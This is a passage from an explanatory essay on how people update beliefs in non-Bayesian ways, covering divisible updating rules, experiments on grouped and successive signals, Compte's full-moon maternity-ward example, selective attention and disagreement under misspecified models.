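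Other experiments with uninformative evidence have given mixed results, though in the Siena theft story people's beliefs also moved towards 50%. If merely considering evidence can weaken a belief, updating often can weaken it repeatedly. Benjamin and colleagues point out that someone who gathers information without thinking about its implications, and updates only when she has to make a decision, would end up closer to the Bayesian belief.

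### Rules that grouping cannot affect

Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, asks which rules are divisible, meaning that they give the same final belief however a person divides up her evidence. Bayes' rule is divisible, but so are others. Cripps assumes that uninformative evidence changes nothing, that the labels on signals don't matter, and that beliefs respond continuously and can reach any level if the evidence is strong enough. Under any divisible rule that meets these assumptions, the person converts her belief into a different probability by a fixed formula, updates that by Bayes' rule, and converts the result back.

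Someone who halves the logarithm of every likelihood ratio follows a rule of this kind. She treats a signal of strength 4 as if it had strength 2, so two such signals taken separately multiply her odds by 4. As a batch, they have strength 16, which she treats as 4, so the result is the same. She learns half as fast as a Bayesian but reaches the same conclusions. Cripps shows that all rules in this class eventually reach the truth if their formula leaves certainty unchanged.

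Compte's tally falls outside the class because it ignores some signals and has only a few states. Jakobsen's cells and base-rate neglect also fall outside it. As Cripps observes, predicting the beliefs of people who follow such rules requires a theory of when they update.

The example in Cripps also shows that larger batches don't always help. A woman waiting for a bus wonders whether the service is good or bad. She is cautious, so each time she updates, she moves only a fixed part of the way from her current belief to the Bayesian one. Suppose she starts at 50% and moves half the way, and a minute without a bus is half as likely if the service is good as if it is bad. After five minutes without a bus, a Bayesian would put the chance of a good service at 3%. The woman, if she updates every minute, puts it at 17%. A second woman with the same prior and the same caution arrives after the five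 minutes, learns that no bus has come in that time, and updates once, to 27%.

The gap matters more the longer they wait. The first woman's belief in a good service approaches zero. The second woman's belief can never fall below 25% if she always updates just once on the whole wait, because she keeps half of her original prior however strong the evidence is. Each update reduces the influence of the starting belief, so frequent updating helps people who give that belief too much weight and harms those who give it too little.

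### Experiments on grouped and successive signals

People respond differently to the same evidence when it is grouped differently. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Suzanne Shu and George Wu in which people saw ten signals one at a time, in twos, or in fives. Their final beliefs differed depending on the grouping, which rules out a simple whole-history rule for people in general.

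In *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, Agranov and Reshidi (2026) ran a much larger experiment that compared showing people two signals together with showing them the same two signals one after the other. They recruited 1,202 people online, about 100 for each version of the task. Participants used two signals of known accuracy to judge whether a project had succeeded or failed, with both outcomes equally likely at first. Each person judged 20 projects and learned the result after each one. The table shows the average probability that people gave to success when the more accurate signal indicated failure and the less accurate one indicated success.

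| Accuracy of the signals | Bayesian | Both together | More accurate first | Less accurate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 41% | 42% | 61% | 32% |
| 85% and 95% | 23% | 33% | 64% | 25% |

When the two signals were similarly accurate, people who saw them together were almost exactly right on average. People who saw them one after the other gave too much weight to the second, even though the screen reminded them of the first. When the more accurate signal came first, it lost most of its advantage, and the average answer fell on the wrong side of 50%. Practice made little difference.

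People who saw both signals together still got the harder problem in the second row wrong. They underestimated how much better a 95% accurate signal is than an 85% accurate one, and gave success too high a probability. Showing the more accurate signal last brought people closest to the Bayesian answer, but Agranov and Reshidi attribute this to two errors that cancel out. Batching may therefore fail to improve beliefs in other settings too, since it depends on people's ability to combine the signals within a batch.

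The results go in the direction that base-rate neglect predicts, but no single value of α fits them all. The averages in the first row fit an α of about 0.54 when the more accurate signal comes first and 0.70 when it comes last. In the second row, the corresponding values are 0.40 and slightly above 1. These are rough estimates from average answers, but they differ too much to describe a person who discounts all old evidence at one fixed rate.

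A further experiment casts doubt on the idea that people update from their latest belief at all. Benjamin and colleagues assume that they do, call this assumption their "major modeling gambit", and say they know of no direct test of it. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) tests it directly. Each participant saw four cards drawn with replacement from one of two decks and gave a probability after every card. Later, each participant was given a series of priors and updated once from each. Sarnoff could then compare how the same person updated from about the same probability, on the same kind of card, when they had formed that probability from earlier cards and when the experimenter had supplied it.

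People were more confident when they had seen the earlier cards themselves, whereas the two answers would have matched if only the latest belief mattered. When a fourth card agreed with most of the previous ones, the gap was 6.9 percentage points with cards that were 60% accurate and 13.6 points with cards that were 80% accurate. People were also more confident after a longer series with the same balance of evidence. For example, they gave higher probabilities after two blue cards and one orange card than after a single blue card, though both justify the same belief.

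Sarnoff concludes that people look at the series as a whole, which is closer to Jakobsen's whole-history rule than to either signal-by-signal rule. This conclusion also counts against Compte's tally, which does not explain a larger response late in a series.

However, between a quarter and a third of the participants reacted so strongly to a final card that contradicted the others that they often ended up favouring the wrong deck. Among the rest, the order of the cards made almost no difference. The screen showed every card drawn so far, which made it easy to consider them together. A midwife has no such display of her past nights at work, so she may have to rely on her current belief much more than these participants did.

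None of these experiments ran long enough to test long-run beliefs. Agranov and Reshidi's participants saw two signals per problem and started afresh with each project, Sarnoff's saw four, and Shu and Wu's saw ten. Ten signals in batches of five allow only two updates, far too few for a tally across five states to stabilize. A test with batches of 20 would need at least 200 signals per person on a single question, and a comparison group that updated after every signal.

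## How outcomes are pooled into categories

A midwife who treats days with three births and days with twelve as equally quiet is pooling different outcomes. Pooling usually only slows a Bayesian's learning, but it can leave Compte's updater with no evidence on one side, as in his full-moon example.

### Busy days under a full moon

Compte imagines a maternity ward with an average of ten births a day. The daily number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The ward has enough staff for twelve births a day, and more than that creates tension. A full moon lasts three days out of thirty.

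The updater compares the hypothesis that the moon has no effect with the hypothesis that a full moon raises births by 20%. The overall average is ten births a day under both, so the second implies an average of 11.8 on full-moon days and 9.8 on other days. She records whether the moon is full and how far the number of births exceeds twelve, and pools all days with twelve births or fewer as "no tension".

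| Kind of day | Share of days if there is no effect | Strength | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full moon, tension | 2.1% | 1.41 (13 births) to 4.42 (20 births) | effect |
| Full moon, no tension | 7.9% | 1.31 | no effect |
| Other day, tension | 18.8% | 1.06 (13 births) to 1.22 (20 births) | no effect |
| Other day, no tension | 71.2% | 1.02 | effect |

If β is above 0.31, she counts only tense days under a full moon, and all of these favour the effect. (An ordinary day with 24 births or more would also have a strength above 1.31, but such days would occur on the ward only about once every 25 years.) Even if the moon has no effect, a tense full-moon day occurs about once in 48 days, so with K = 2 she reaches the top of her tally after about three months. With d = 3 and an even prior, she is then 90% sure of the effect, and hardly anything she sees later can change her belief.

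Pooling makes the quiet full-moon days weak evidence against the effect. A full-moon day with five births counts against the effect with a strength of 2.6, and one with eight births does so with a strength of 1.6. But the same category includes days with twelve births, which favour the effect with a strength of 1.2. The likelihood ratio of a pooled category is a weighted average of its members' ratios, so pooling weakens the evidence from the most informative days. She keeps the tense days separate, which preserves the strongest evidence for the effect.

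### Keeping the quiet days apart

If she records the exact number of births and β is 0.4, full-moon days with eight births or fewer now count against the effect, and those with 13 or more still count for it. The problem then becomes regular. If the effect is real, 70% of the signals she counts favour it, and if it isn't, 61% oppose it. With K = 2, she leans the right way 83% of the time if the effect is real and 67% of the time if it isn't.

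The next table gives the share of counted signals that favour the effect. In a regular problem, this share is above one half only if the effect is real.

| β | Pooled, effect real | Pooled, no effect | Exact numbers, effect real | Exact numbers, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 73% | just under 50% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 12% | 53% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 20% | 64% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 39% |
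| 1 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 27% |

With pooling, lowering the threshold only changes the direction of her error. For β between about 0.02 and 0.31, she counts the quiet full-moon days and often some tense ordinary days. These outnumber the tense full-moon days, so she rejects the effect even if it is real. Below 0.02, she also counts the quiet ordinary days, which are so common that she believes in the effect again, whether or not it is real.

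With exact numbers, the problem is regular for any β between about 0.15 and 2. At lower thresholds, the evidence on the two sides is so nearly balanced that a tiny change in β can switch the problem between regular and irregular. Ignoring weak evidence therefore helps her in this example, as long as she hasn't already weakened one side by pooling.

She doesn't need exact numbers to avoid the error. Two categories are enough if she draws the line between them in the right place. Suppose she merely calls each day quiet or busy, with β still at 0.4. She then ignores all ordinary days, so only full-moon days matter:

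| Days she calls quiet | Strength of a quiet full moon, against the effect | Strength of a busy full moon, for the effect | Her tally drifts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 births | 1.95 | 1.24 | no effect, whichever is true |
| Up to 10 births | 1.57 | 1.51 | whichever is true |
| Up to 12 births | 1.31 | 1.91 | the effect, whichever is true |

The rarer category provides the stronger evidence. On a ward where only unusually quiet days stood out, she would wrongly dismiss a real effect. The line on Compte's ward is at twelve because staff become overstretched at that point, not because it helps test a theory about the moon. He adds that low numbers may be hard to observe anyway, because planned deliveries obscure how few unplanned ones there were.

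Compte points out that a threshold is itself a form of pooling. It merges the signals the updater ignores with the times when no signal arrived. A Bayesian who knew about the threshold would learn something from the absence of a counted signal. Compte's updater usually wouldn't, because that absence would itself be too weak a signal to pass the threshold.

### What birth records show

The 20% effect in the example doesn't exist, and it would be easy to detect if it did. Margot (2015), in *No Evidence of Purported Lunar Effect on Hospital Admission Rates*, reviews studies that found no link between births and the moon's phase, including one of 564,039 births in North Carolina and one of 167,956 in Phoenix. An earlier study covered 11,961 births over four years at one Los Angeles hospital, or about eight a day. If births there varied roughly as they do in Compte's model, this record alone would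 be more than enough to rule out a 20% rise.

It is less clear whether there is a much smaller effect. *An Overview of Monthly Rhythms and Clocks* (Raible, Takekata and Tessmar-Raible, 2017) describes reports of lunar rhythms in human conception and birth rates as controversial. Pyne's *By the Numbers* reports that the American astronomer Daniel Caton found no influence of the moon's phase in 70 million US births. His earlier analysis of 45 million births had suggested a weak peak, but *Natality and the Moon Revisited* (Caton, 2002) placed it near the third quarter, about a week after the full moon.

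French records show a small excess of births at full moon. Charpentier and Causeur (2009), in *Large-scale significance testing of the full Moon effect on deliveries*, examined each lunar cycle from 1968 to 2005. In about one cycle a year, the birth rate was significantly higher during the six days around the full moon than in the rest of the cycle. This happened four times as often as it did for other six-day periods.

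In *Slightly more births at full moon*, Chambat, Fougères and Elyildirim (2021) analysed 50 years of French data covering 38.7 million births. After removing other patterns in the data, they found slightly more births on the day of the full moon and the day after. The excess at full moon was only about 0.4%, but variation of this size over the lunar month would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00005). They didn't investigate the cause but suspect a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people's belief in the effect changes what they do. The two French studies probably share much of their data, so the second adds little independent confirmation.

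An effect of 0.4% is too small to explain what midwives believe. On Compte's ward, even a Bayesian with perfect records would need more than 2,000 years, on average, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the effect. Twenty years of work is far too short to notice it, so a midwife who thinks she has must have seen something else.

Charpentier and Causeur describe the belief that the full moon affects people as widespread, even among medical staff. WHYY's *Are mothers more likely to give birth during a full moon?* tells of a midwife who remained convinced that full moons bring more births after her friend Margot told her that the numbers didn't support it. *Psychiatric Presentations During All 4 Phases of the Lunar Cycle* (2017) puts the share of mental health workers who link illness to the full moon at up to 81%. The NESS (2015), a sceptics' website, cites a survey in which 43% of adults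 believed in a lunar effect. These figures are only roughly comparable because they concern different claims, but Margot also reports that the belief is much more common among nurses than among the general public.

Compte's model would explain this difference, because nurses see far more busy full-moon nights than other people do. But nurses also hear the theory from one another, an explanation Margot considers along with people's tendency to notice and remember events that support their beliefs. The surveys can't show how much each contributes.

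### Looking at the moon only on busy days

Compte also considers pooling that results from attention. People look for explanations of unusual events. A midwife who has had a terrible night may wonder whether the moon was full, but after a quiet night the question doesn't occur to her. She therefore pools all quiet nights, with or without a full moon, into one category. This category is slightly more common if the moon has no effect, with a strength of only 1.003.

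She has lost the quiet full-moon days, which were her best evidence against the effect. That leaves the tense ordinary days, whose strength rarely exceeds 1.2. A threshold of about 0.15 is now enough to make her believe in the effect whether or not it is real, compared with 0.31 when she always noted the moon.

The Conversation's *Monday's medical myth* describes a scene of this kind. On a busy night in an emergency department, a nurse remarks that there must be a full moon. A junior doctor can't remember what the moon looked like and doesn't check, but keeps the story to tell later. Her mistake goes beyond pooling, because she may be remembering a coincidence that never happened. Compte's model leaves out this source of error, because its updater correctly reads every signal she counts.

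The NESS describes a nurse who blamed a busy shift on a full moon when the moon wasn't full, and brushed the mistake aside. Compte's model predicts this apparent stubbornness. A busy shift without a full moon is weak evidence against the effect, and the updater ignores it even if someone points it out.

Attention can also depend on a person's beliefs. In *Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2009), a person records a factor only if he thinks it likely enough to help him predict the outcome. If he starts out doubtful, he may never record it, and so never learn that it matters. He updates by Bayes' rule on what he does record, but doesn't allow for what is missing.

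In Schwartzstein's example, a student tries to predict whether people will be friendly. Everyone is friendly during recreation and nobody is friendly at work, but the student doesn't notice the setting. He meets professors mostly at work and other people mostly during recreation, so he comes to expect professors to be friendly 29% of the time and other people 62% of the time. Because he pools work with recreation, he wrongly concludes that being a professor makes people less friendly, and more encounters make him more confident in this.

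Schwartzstein also considers a person whose attention fluctuates. If he sometimes notes the setting by chance, he gradually learns to pay attention to it. How quickly he learns depends on how hard it is to explain his experience without the setting, so a large bias is not necessarily corrected quickly.

### Fans and critics who ask different questions

The philosopher Kevin Dorst gives a simpler example in "Ideological Bayesians", which he presents as work in progress. A professor called Polder makes 100 comments. Each has a 50% chance of being aggressive and, independently, a 50% chance of being insightful. His fans and critics hear every comment, but each listener asks only one question about each.

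If a comment is aggressive, the critics notice that. If it isn't, they ask instead whether it was insightful. They therefore become certain that every aggressive comment was aggressive, but give each of the others a 50% chance of having been aggressive too. Their average estimate is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

The fans do the same with insight. They notice every insightful comment, and ask whether a comment was aggressive only if it wasn't insightful. Whether they ask doesn't depend on whether the comment was aggressive, so they correctly estimate that about 50% were aggressive. The errors are reversed for insight, where the fans estimate 75% and the critics 50%. In Dorst's simulation, a typical critic is over 99% sure that more than 55 of the comments were aggressive, while a typical fan gives this a probability of around 10%.

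A weaker habit has a smaller effect. Suppose the critics check for aggression 90% of the time when a comment is aggressive and 50% of the time when it isn't. By the same arithmetic, they estimate that 60% of the comments were aggressive. Dorst conjectures that almost any link between the question a person asks and the true answer will produce errors of this kind, but has no proof.

Dorst's listeners have no threshold and no memory limit, and everything they notice is true, so selective attention can cause lasting errors without the other parts of Compte's model. But the listeners know the professor's general tendencies from the start and estimate only what happened in these 100 comments. If the critics were also using the comments to learn how aggressive he generally is, and treated the comments they hadn't checked as a random sample, they would do even worse. They would eventually conclude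 that he is always aggressive, because every comment they had checked for aggression was aggressive.

A critic who understood her own habit would avoid this mistake. When she asked about insight, she could infer that the comment wasn't aggressive, because otherwise she would have noticed. With the weaker habit, a comment she hadn't checked would have a 17% chance of being aggressive, and using 17% instead of 50% would bring her average estimate back to 50%. Dorst doubts that people know their own habits of attention well enough to make these corrections.

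### What a Bayesian could still learn

The midwife's habit is less misleading than the critics'. If she checks the moon only on busy days and treats quiet days as no evidence, she still reaches the truth, whether or not there is an effect, as long as she remembers everything and otherwise gives every signal its exact weight. The quiet days she leaves out are almost neutral when taken together. She decides whether to check by the number of births, and then records the moon whether or not it is full. She would make the critics' mistake if she recorded the moon only when it was full.

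A Bayesian who understands the selection can check what share of busy days have a full moon. That share would be 10% if the moon has no effect and about 19% if a full moon raises births by 20%. To make this comparison, she needs to know only that a tenth of all days have a full moon, which she can look up in an almanac.

The next table shows roughly how long such a Bayesian needs, on average, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the effect if it doesn't exist. In the first four rows, she also knows the exact number of births on each busy day she records.

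| What she records | Days needed |
|---|---|
| Births and moon, every day | 440 |
| The same, with all days up to twelve births pooled as quiet | 680 |
| The moon on busy days only | 950 |
| Busy full-moon days only, with the total number of days known | 1,050 |
| Whether each day was busy, but never the moon | 370,000 |
| That busy full-moon days happened, but not how many days passed | never |

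Even a record that lists only the coincidences is almost as useful as the one above it, as long as she knows how many days it covers. She would expect about two coincidences in 100 days if there is no effect and about four if there is, so each day without a coincidence is slight evidence against an effect.

If she never records the moon, she can learn only from the overall share of busy days, which the effect raises from 20.8% to 21.1%. She would need about a thousand years to tell the two hypotheses apart. They are still distinguishable, so the Bayesian guarantee still holds, but learning is too slow to help anyone working on a ward.

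The guarantee fails in the last row, where the only data are busy full-moon days. Every entry is the same under both hypotheses, so each has a strength of exactly 1, and a Bayesian would keep her prior however many she collected. A midwife is in this position if her only evidence is the busy full-moon nights she remembers and she has no idea how many other nights she has forgotten.

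## Prior views about how the signals are generated

A person who records every outcome still has to judge how strong each one is as evidence. Compte remarks in a footnote that any prior view about how signals are generated can change their perceived strength and so distort beliefs. He doesn't develop the point, but the consequences are easy to work out from his model.

### Trusting different sources

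Suppose two newspapers report on the same question, and every report favours either hypothesis 1 or hypothesis 2. A reader who thinks a newspaper is 65% reliable expects 65% of its reports to favour the true hypothesis, whichever that is. For her, each report has a strength of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Reports from a newspaper she thinks is 58% reliable have a strength of only 1.38. If β is 0.5, she counts every report from the first newspaper and none from the second. The cutoff is 60% reliability, so a difference of a few percentage points in how reliable she thinks a source is can determine whether it affects her beliefs.

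A second reader has the same threshold but reverses the first reader's trust in the newspapers. Both read the whole record, but each counts only the half that the other ignores.

How much this matters depends on how the newspapers report. If both are really 60% reliable and make their mistakes independently, the reports each reader counts mostly favour the truth. With K = 2, each reader leans the right way 64% of the time, and the two lean opposite ways about a quarter of the time. The first newspaper might instead favour hypothesis 1 in 70% of its reports, whichever hypothesis is true, and the second might favour hypothesis 2 just as often. The readers would then lean opposite ways 69% of the time, each usually towards the hypothesis favoured by the newspaper she trusts.

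The readers would disagree in this way even if they used no threshold, remembered everything and weighed each report exactly as their trust implies. A report from the trusted newspaper would then move a reader's log odds by 0.62, and one from the other newspaper by 0.32. After about 60 reports from each slanted newspaper, one reader would give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of hypothesis 1 and the other the same odds in favor of hypothesis 2. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly but to false probabilities, so their disagreement comes from a wrong model. If both newspapers were honest, both readers would reach the truth but still disagree about which newspaper was better.

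*Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Liang (not the Liang who wrote the lecture notes) in which people underreacted to reports from sources of uncertain accuracy. In Compte's model, such underreaction could push a useful source below the threshold. Huang also cites a theoretical result by Min (2026), in which a person who is slightly uncertain about the signals ends up consulting only a familiar source, even though an unfamiliar one is more informative. She would then have no chance to find out that she had misjudged the unfamiliar source.

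### Doubt about what the signals mean

The readers might do better if they admitted that they don't know how reliable the newspapers are. Liang shows that a Bayesian who is certain how reliable her signals are behaves strangely. Suppose she is certain that signal *a* has a probability of 65% under hypothesis A and 35% under hypothesis B, and she sees 100 *a*'s in a row. She becomes almost certain of A, but she still predicts that only 65% of future signals will be *a*'s. She attributes the run to luck, even though its probability under her own model is less than one in a billion billion.

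Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that a tiny amount of doubt about how signals are generated can stop two Bayesians from ever agreeing. In their leading example, which Liang also works through, two people watch the same endless series of *a*'s and *b*'s. Suppose the first thinks that about 65% of signals match the true hypothesis (*a*'s if it is A, *b*'s if it is B), and the second thinks that about 70% do. Each is 99% sure that her figure is right to within one percentage point, and leaves the other 1% for the possibility that the matching rate is anything from 0% to 100%.

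In the long run, both people know the exact share of *a*'s. If it is 70%, the second person sees the share she expected under A, and her odds on A rise by a factor of about 5,000. The first person expected either 65% or 35%. She can explain 70% only through the possibility she thought had a 1% chance, which makes 70% equally probable under A and B. She therefore learns nothing from the signals about which is true and returns to her prior.

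The table shows the two people's final beliefs if the first initially gives A a probability of 33% and the second gives it 67%.

| Long-run share of *a*'s | First person's belief in A | Second person's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 65% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 35% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| 30% | 33% | under 0.1% |

The gap is at least 33 percentage points whatever the share turns out to be. Smaller doubts or more similar expectations don't close it, as long as each person remains confident that the other's figure is wrong. If both start at 50%, each is at least 99% sure that she will learn the truth while the other stays at 50%, so both expect to disagree.

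The cause here is missing identification, meaning that different combinations of hypothesis and signal probabilities predict the same evidence. As Liang points out, an endless run of *a*'s is equally consistent with A being true and signals always matching the truth, and with B being true and signals never matching it. The two people's forecasts of future signals still merge, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, and they disagree only about what the signals show.

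This disagreement can take a long time to appear. If 70% of the signals are *a*'s, the first person initially attributes the difference from 65% to chance. After 500 signals she is still 99% sure of A, much like the second person. Her belief then falls to 90% after 1,000 signals, 49% after 1,750 and 35% after 2,500. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that when doubts are small enough, beliefs that would merge without them stay close for a long period before they separate. Many everyday disagreements probably involve too few signals for this theory to explain them.

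The size of the gap also depends on the form of the doubt. The main theorem states that for every model without doubt, some form of vanishingly small doubt leaves a lasting gap, but not every form does. For a broad class of cases, the paper shows that agreement is fragile if the probability a person gives to surprising rates falls slowly as those rates get further from what she expected. If the probability falls as quickly as in a normal distribution, the gap vanishes along with the doubt.

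Suppose the probability a person assigns to an observed share of signals favoring A falls slowly, with the square of its distance from the share she expected. If she expects 65% when A is true and 35% when it is false, and she sees 70%, the observed share is seven times closer to the first figure than to the second, so her odds on A rise by a factor of 49. Her belief in A rises from 33% to 96%, close to that of someone who expected 70%. But if she had expected 60% or 40% and had seen 80%, her belief would have risen to only 67%, while someone who expected 80% would have become almost certain of A. With this kind of doubt, two people end up far apart only if their expectations were quite different.

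One objection is that people usually know which way a signal points, even if they don't know how strong it is. Compte assumes this of his updater. In the example, a person who was certain that *a*'s favour A would believe A whenever more than half the signals were *a*'s, so the disagreement would disappear. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that such certainty is less reasonable than it looks. Nuclear residue at three sites would seem to prove that a country has a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the measurements were wrong.

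Knowing which hypothesis each signal favours isn't always enough to learn which one is true. Suppose that 60% of signals are *a*'s. A could be true, with *a*'s making up 60% of signals under A and 40% under B. Or B could be true, with *a*'s making up 70% under A and 60% under B. Signal *a* favours A in both cases, and the observed share is 60% in both, so observers can't use it to tell the cases apart.

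Missing identification can also divide people who start with identical beliefs. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies Bayesians who hear reports through chains of other people. At each step, a message of 1 may turn into a 0, or a 0 into a 1. If each error happens 10% of the time, then after five steps 66% of messages are 1 when the truth is 1, and 34% are 1 when the truth is 0. After 20 steps, the shares are 50.6% and 49.4%.

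When the chains are long, a person can learn the truth from enough messages only if they know the error rates exactly. With even slight uncertainty about those rates, they can't tell whether a difference in the messages reflects the truth or a small tendency to exaggerate in one direction. People close to the original sources therefore learn the truth, while distant people stay near their priors however many messages they receive.

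In Huang's own model, observers also learn indirectly. They see what others choose but not the signals behind those choices, and they want to know whether the signals are informative. Suppose that informative signals are normally distributed with a variance of one and a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the truth, while useless signals have a mean of zero. If the useless signals vary less than the informative ones, people soon settle on a single choice even when their signals are useless, so an observer can't tell informed agreement from imitation. If the useless signals vary more, people never stop switching between choices, so an observer can tell that the signals are useless. An observer who saw the signals directly would eventually learn whether they were informative in either case.

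### Certainty about a wrong model

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, classify what can happen when people misread evidence about two hypotheses. The people in their framework use Bayes' rule but may be wrongly certain of the signal probabilities or of how other people think. Bohren and Hauser take a person who is almost certain of one hypothesis and check whether, under her own model, the evidence she will then see fits that hypothesis better than the other. If it does, certainty in that hypothesis is stable, and her belief tends to move closer to it.

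| Outcome | What happens in the long run | Which certainty is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct learning | People become sure of the truth | only the true one |
| Incorrect learning | People become sure of the false hypothesis | only the false one |
| Path-dependent learning | People may become sure of either, depending on the evidence they happen to see early on | both |
| Cyclical learning | Beliefs never settle | neither |
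| Entrenched disagreement | Different people become sure of different hypotheses | a different one for different people |

Path dependence and cycles arise when people's beliefs affect the evidence they see or how they read it. For example, people who copy one another make choices that largely repeat the same information. Those who underestimate the repetition may settle on either hypothesis, while those who overestimate it may cycle forever. When the stream of signals and the way people read it are both fixed, Berk's result applies, and each person settles on whichever hypothesis fits best under her own model.

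The two newspaper readers are a case of entrenched disagreement. They disagree about which signals are the strongest evidence for each hypothesis, but Bohren and Hauser show that entrenched disagreement can arise even among people who agree about this. It does require some run of evidence that can separate people's beliefs.

Bohren and Hauser also prove that people whose models are approximately correct almost surely learn the truth. The apparent conflict with Acemoglu and colleagues' result comes from the two papers' different assumptions about doubt. When 70% of signals match the truth, a person who is certain that the figure is 65% attributes the difference to chance and correctly becomes sure of A. The person who allowed a 1% chance that her figure was wrong ends up back at her prior. Her doubt would have protected her from the absurd forecasts in Liang's example, but here it prevents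 her from learning. Bohren and Hauser's result also has limits, and they cite work in which small errors do serious damage when there are infinitely many hypotheses or when people's actions reveal too little.

A wrong model can also spread from one person to another. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, suppose that people share their ideas of what each hypothesis predicts as well as their beliefs. In their running example, 80% of a population has had a vaccine and vaccinated people make up 40% of severe cases, which means that the vaccine cuts the risk by five-sixths. Everyone agrees that if the vaccine were useless, vaccinated people would make up 80% of severe cases. Some people expect 40% from a working vaccine, so they read the evidence correctly. Others expect 5%, and they take the same evidence to show that the vaccine is useless, because 40% fits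 a prediction of 80% better than a prediction of 5%.

If the two groups share only their beliefs and have equal influence, the whole population comes to accept the vaccine, because the evidence favours it more strongly under the first interpretation than it counts against it under the second. If they also share interpretations, and the demanding group has 85% of the influence over these, the common expectation for a working vaccine settles at about 7% and everyone becomes sure that the vaccine doesn't work. Sharing interpretations can also correct a population's beliefs if the accurate interpretation has more influence. The model assumes that people never check their interpretations against the data, so it probably overstates how long a bad one would last.

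### Limits on what people keep track of

Several theories combine uncertainty about the signals with the kind of mental shortcut that Compte assumes. Loh and Phelan (2018), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, consider evidence that depends on two unknowns but reveals only their combined effect. For example, if growth is weak after a stimulus package, one economist may conclude that stimulus doesn't work, while another concludes that the economy was in worse shape than anyone thought.

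In the formal model, each observation is the number of successes, from 0 to 2, produced by two hidden factors. Suppose that a healthy economy succeeds 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, while a useful stimulus succeeds 70% of the time and a useless one 30%. A result of 1 doesn't show which factor succeeded. An economist who is already fairly sure that the economy is weak and the stimulus useful will credit the stimulus. Each such result raises her odds on a useful stimulus by a factor of about 1.6 and lowers her odds on a healthy economy by about the same factor. A colleague with the opposite view draws the opposite conclusions. If either of them is right, 62% of results will be 1s, which is enough for both to keep growing more certain.

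A full Bayesian would avoid this disagreement. She would track the probability of every combination of factors and notice that results of 2 are more common than results of 0 if the economy is healthy and the stimulus useless, and less common in the opposite case. She would need about 130 observations, on average, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. Loh and Phelan's economists store only one probability for each factor and treat the two as independent. Their disagreement therefore comes from both an identification problem in each observation and limited processing. They still learn the truth when ambiguous results are rare enough.

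Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, attribute the problem to how people remember ambiguous signals. Some signals clearly favour A or B, and others are ambiguous. A person interprets each ambiguous signal as support for whichever hypothesis she currently thinks more likely, and later remembers only that interpretation. In their example, a clear signal is correct two-thirds of the time, so it doubles the odds of the hypothesis it supports. Two people see three clear signals for A, two for B and five ambiguous ones. One starts at 75% for A, interprets all five as support for A and ends at 99.5%. The other starts at 25%, interprets them all as support for B and ends at 2%. If they had ignored the ambiguous signals, they would have ended at 86% and 40%.

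Their disagreement can last forever if clear signals are correct two-thirds of the time and more than a quarter of all signals are ambiguous. Suppose that A is true, half the signals are ambiguous, and a person believes B. She remembers a signal as favouring A only if it is clear and correct, which happens a third of the time, so two-thirds of what she remembers favours B. If clear signals were 90% accurate, more than 44% of all signals would have to be ambiguous for the disagreement to last forever. Limited processing causes the disagreement, because a Bayesian who remembered which signals were ambiguous would ignore them and learn the truth.

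Fryer and colleagues tested the idea online with 608 people, who gave their views on whether human activity causes rising temperatures and whether the death penalty deters murder. On each question they read six summaries of real research, two for, two against and two in between. They rated what each summary showed and then gave their views again. People's prior views affected their ratings, with the average rating differing by 0.8 standard deviations between one extreme of prior opinion and the other.

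The authors also stress that over half the participants moved further from the average view on at least one question. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about three-quarters would have done so if everyone had moved up or down at random on both questions. The spread of opinion grew significantly on climate change but not on the death penalty. The effect on ratings is more convincing, but it doesn't rule out Bayesian reasoning, because someone with good grounds for her view has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it. The authors concede that no experiment could exclude every such explanation.

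Even when a person knows the signal probabilities and interprets each signal correctly, the size of her response can determine whether she learns. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, study the rule

new belief = (1 − w) × Bayesian belief + w × old belief

If w is positive, she moves only part of the way to the Bayesian belief, like the woman waiting for the bus. If w is negative, she overshoots it. Epstein and colleagues prove that underreaction still leads to accurate forecasts, as long as w stays below 1 by some margin and doesn't depend on the signal she is about to see. Overreaction can make her certain of a false hypothesis. Their original proof implied that this could happen with probability above one half, but a later correction shows only that the probability is above zero.

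Suppose signals are 60% accurate and a person changes her belief twice as much as she should after each one. When her belief in the true hypothesis is already very low, a correct signal doubles it and an incorrect one cuts it to a third. Ten signals typically include six correct ones, which together multiply her belief by 64, and four incorrect ones, which divide it by 81, so it keeps shrinking. If she changed her belief only one and a half times as much as she should, the same ten signals would multiply it by about 29 and divide it by 16, so it would recover. Epstein and colleagues conjecture that there is generally such a threshold, below which overreaction is harmless in the long run.

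The form of the overreaction matters as well as its size. Bohren and Hauser model it differently and find that people who learn directly from signals almost surely reach the truth. For instance, a person who doubles every log likelihood ratio exaggerates the evidence for both sides equally, so the total still favours the true hypothesis. But when people learn from one another's choices, the same bias can produce endless cycles.

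The guarantee for underreaction fails if w depends on the current signal. Epstein and colleagues construct a case in which a person never overreacts but is at least as likely to end up with the wrong forecast as the right one. Compte's threshold is also a form of underreaction that depends on the current signal.

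## Why people who see the same evidence can go on disagreeing

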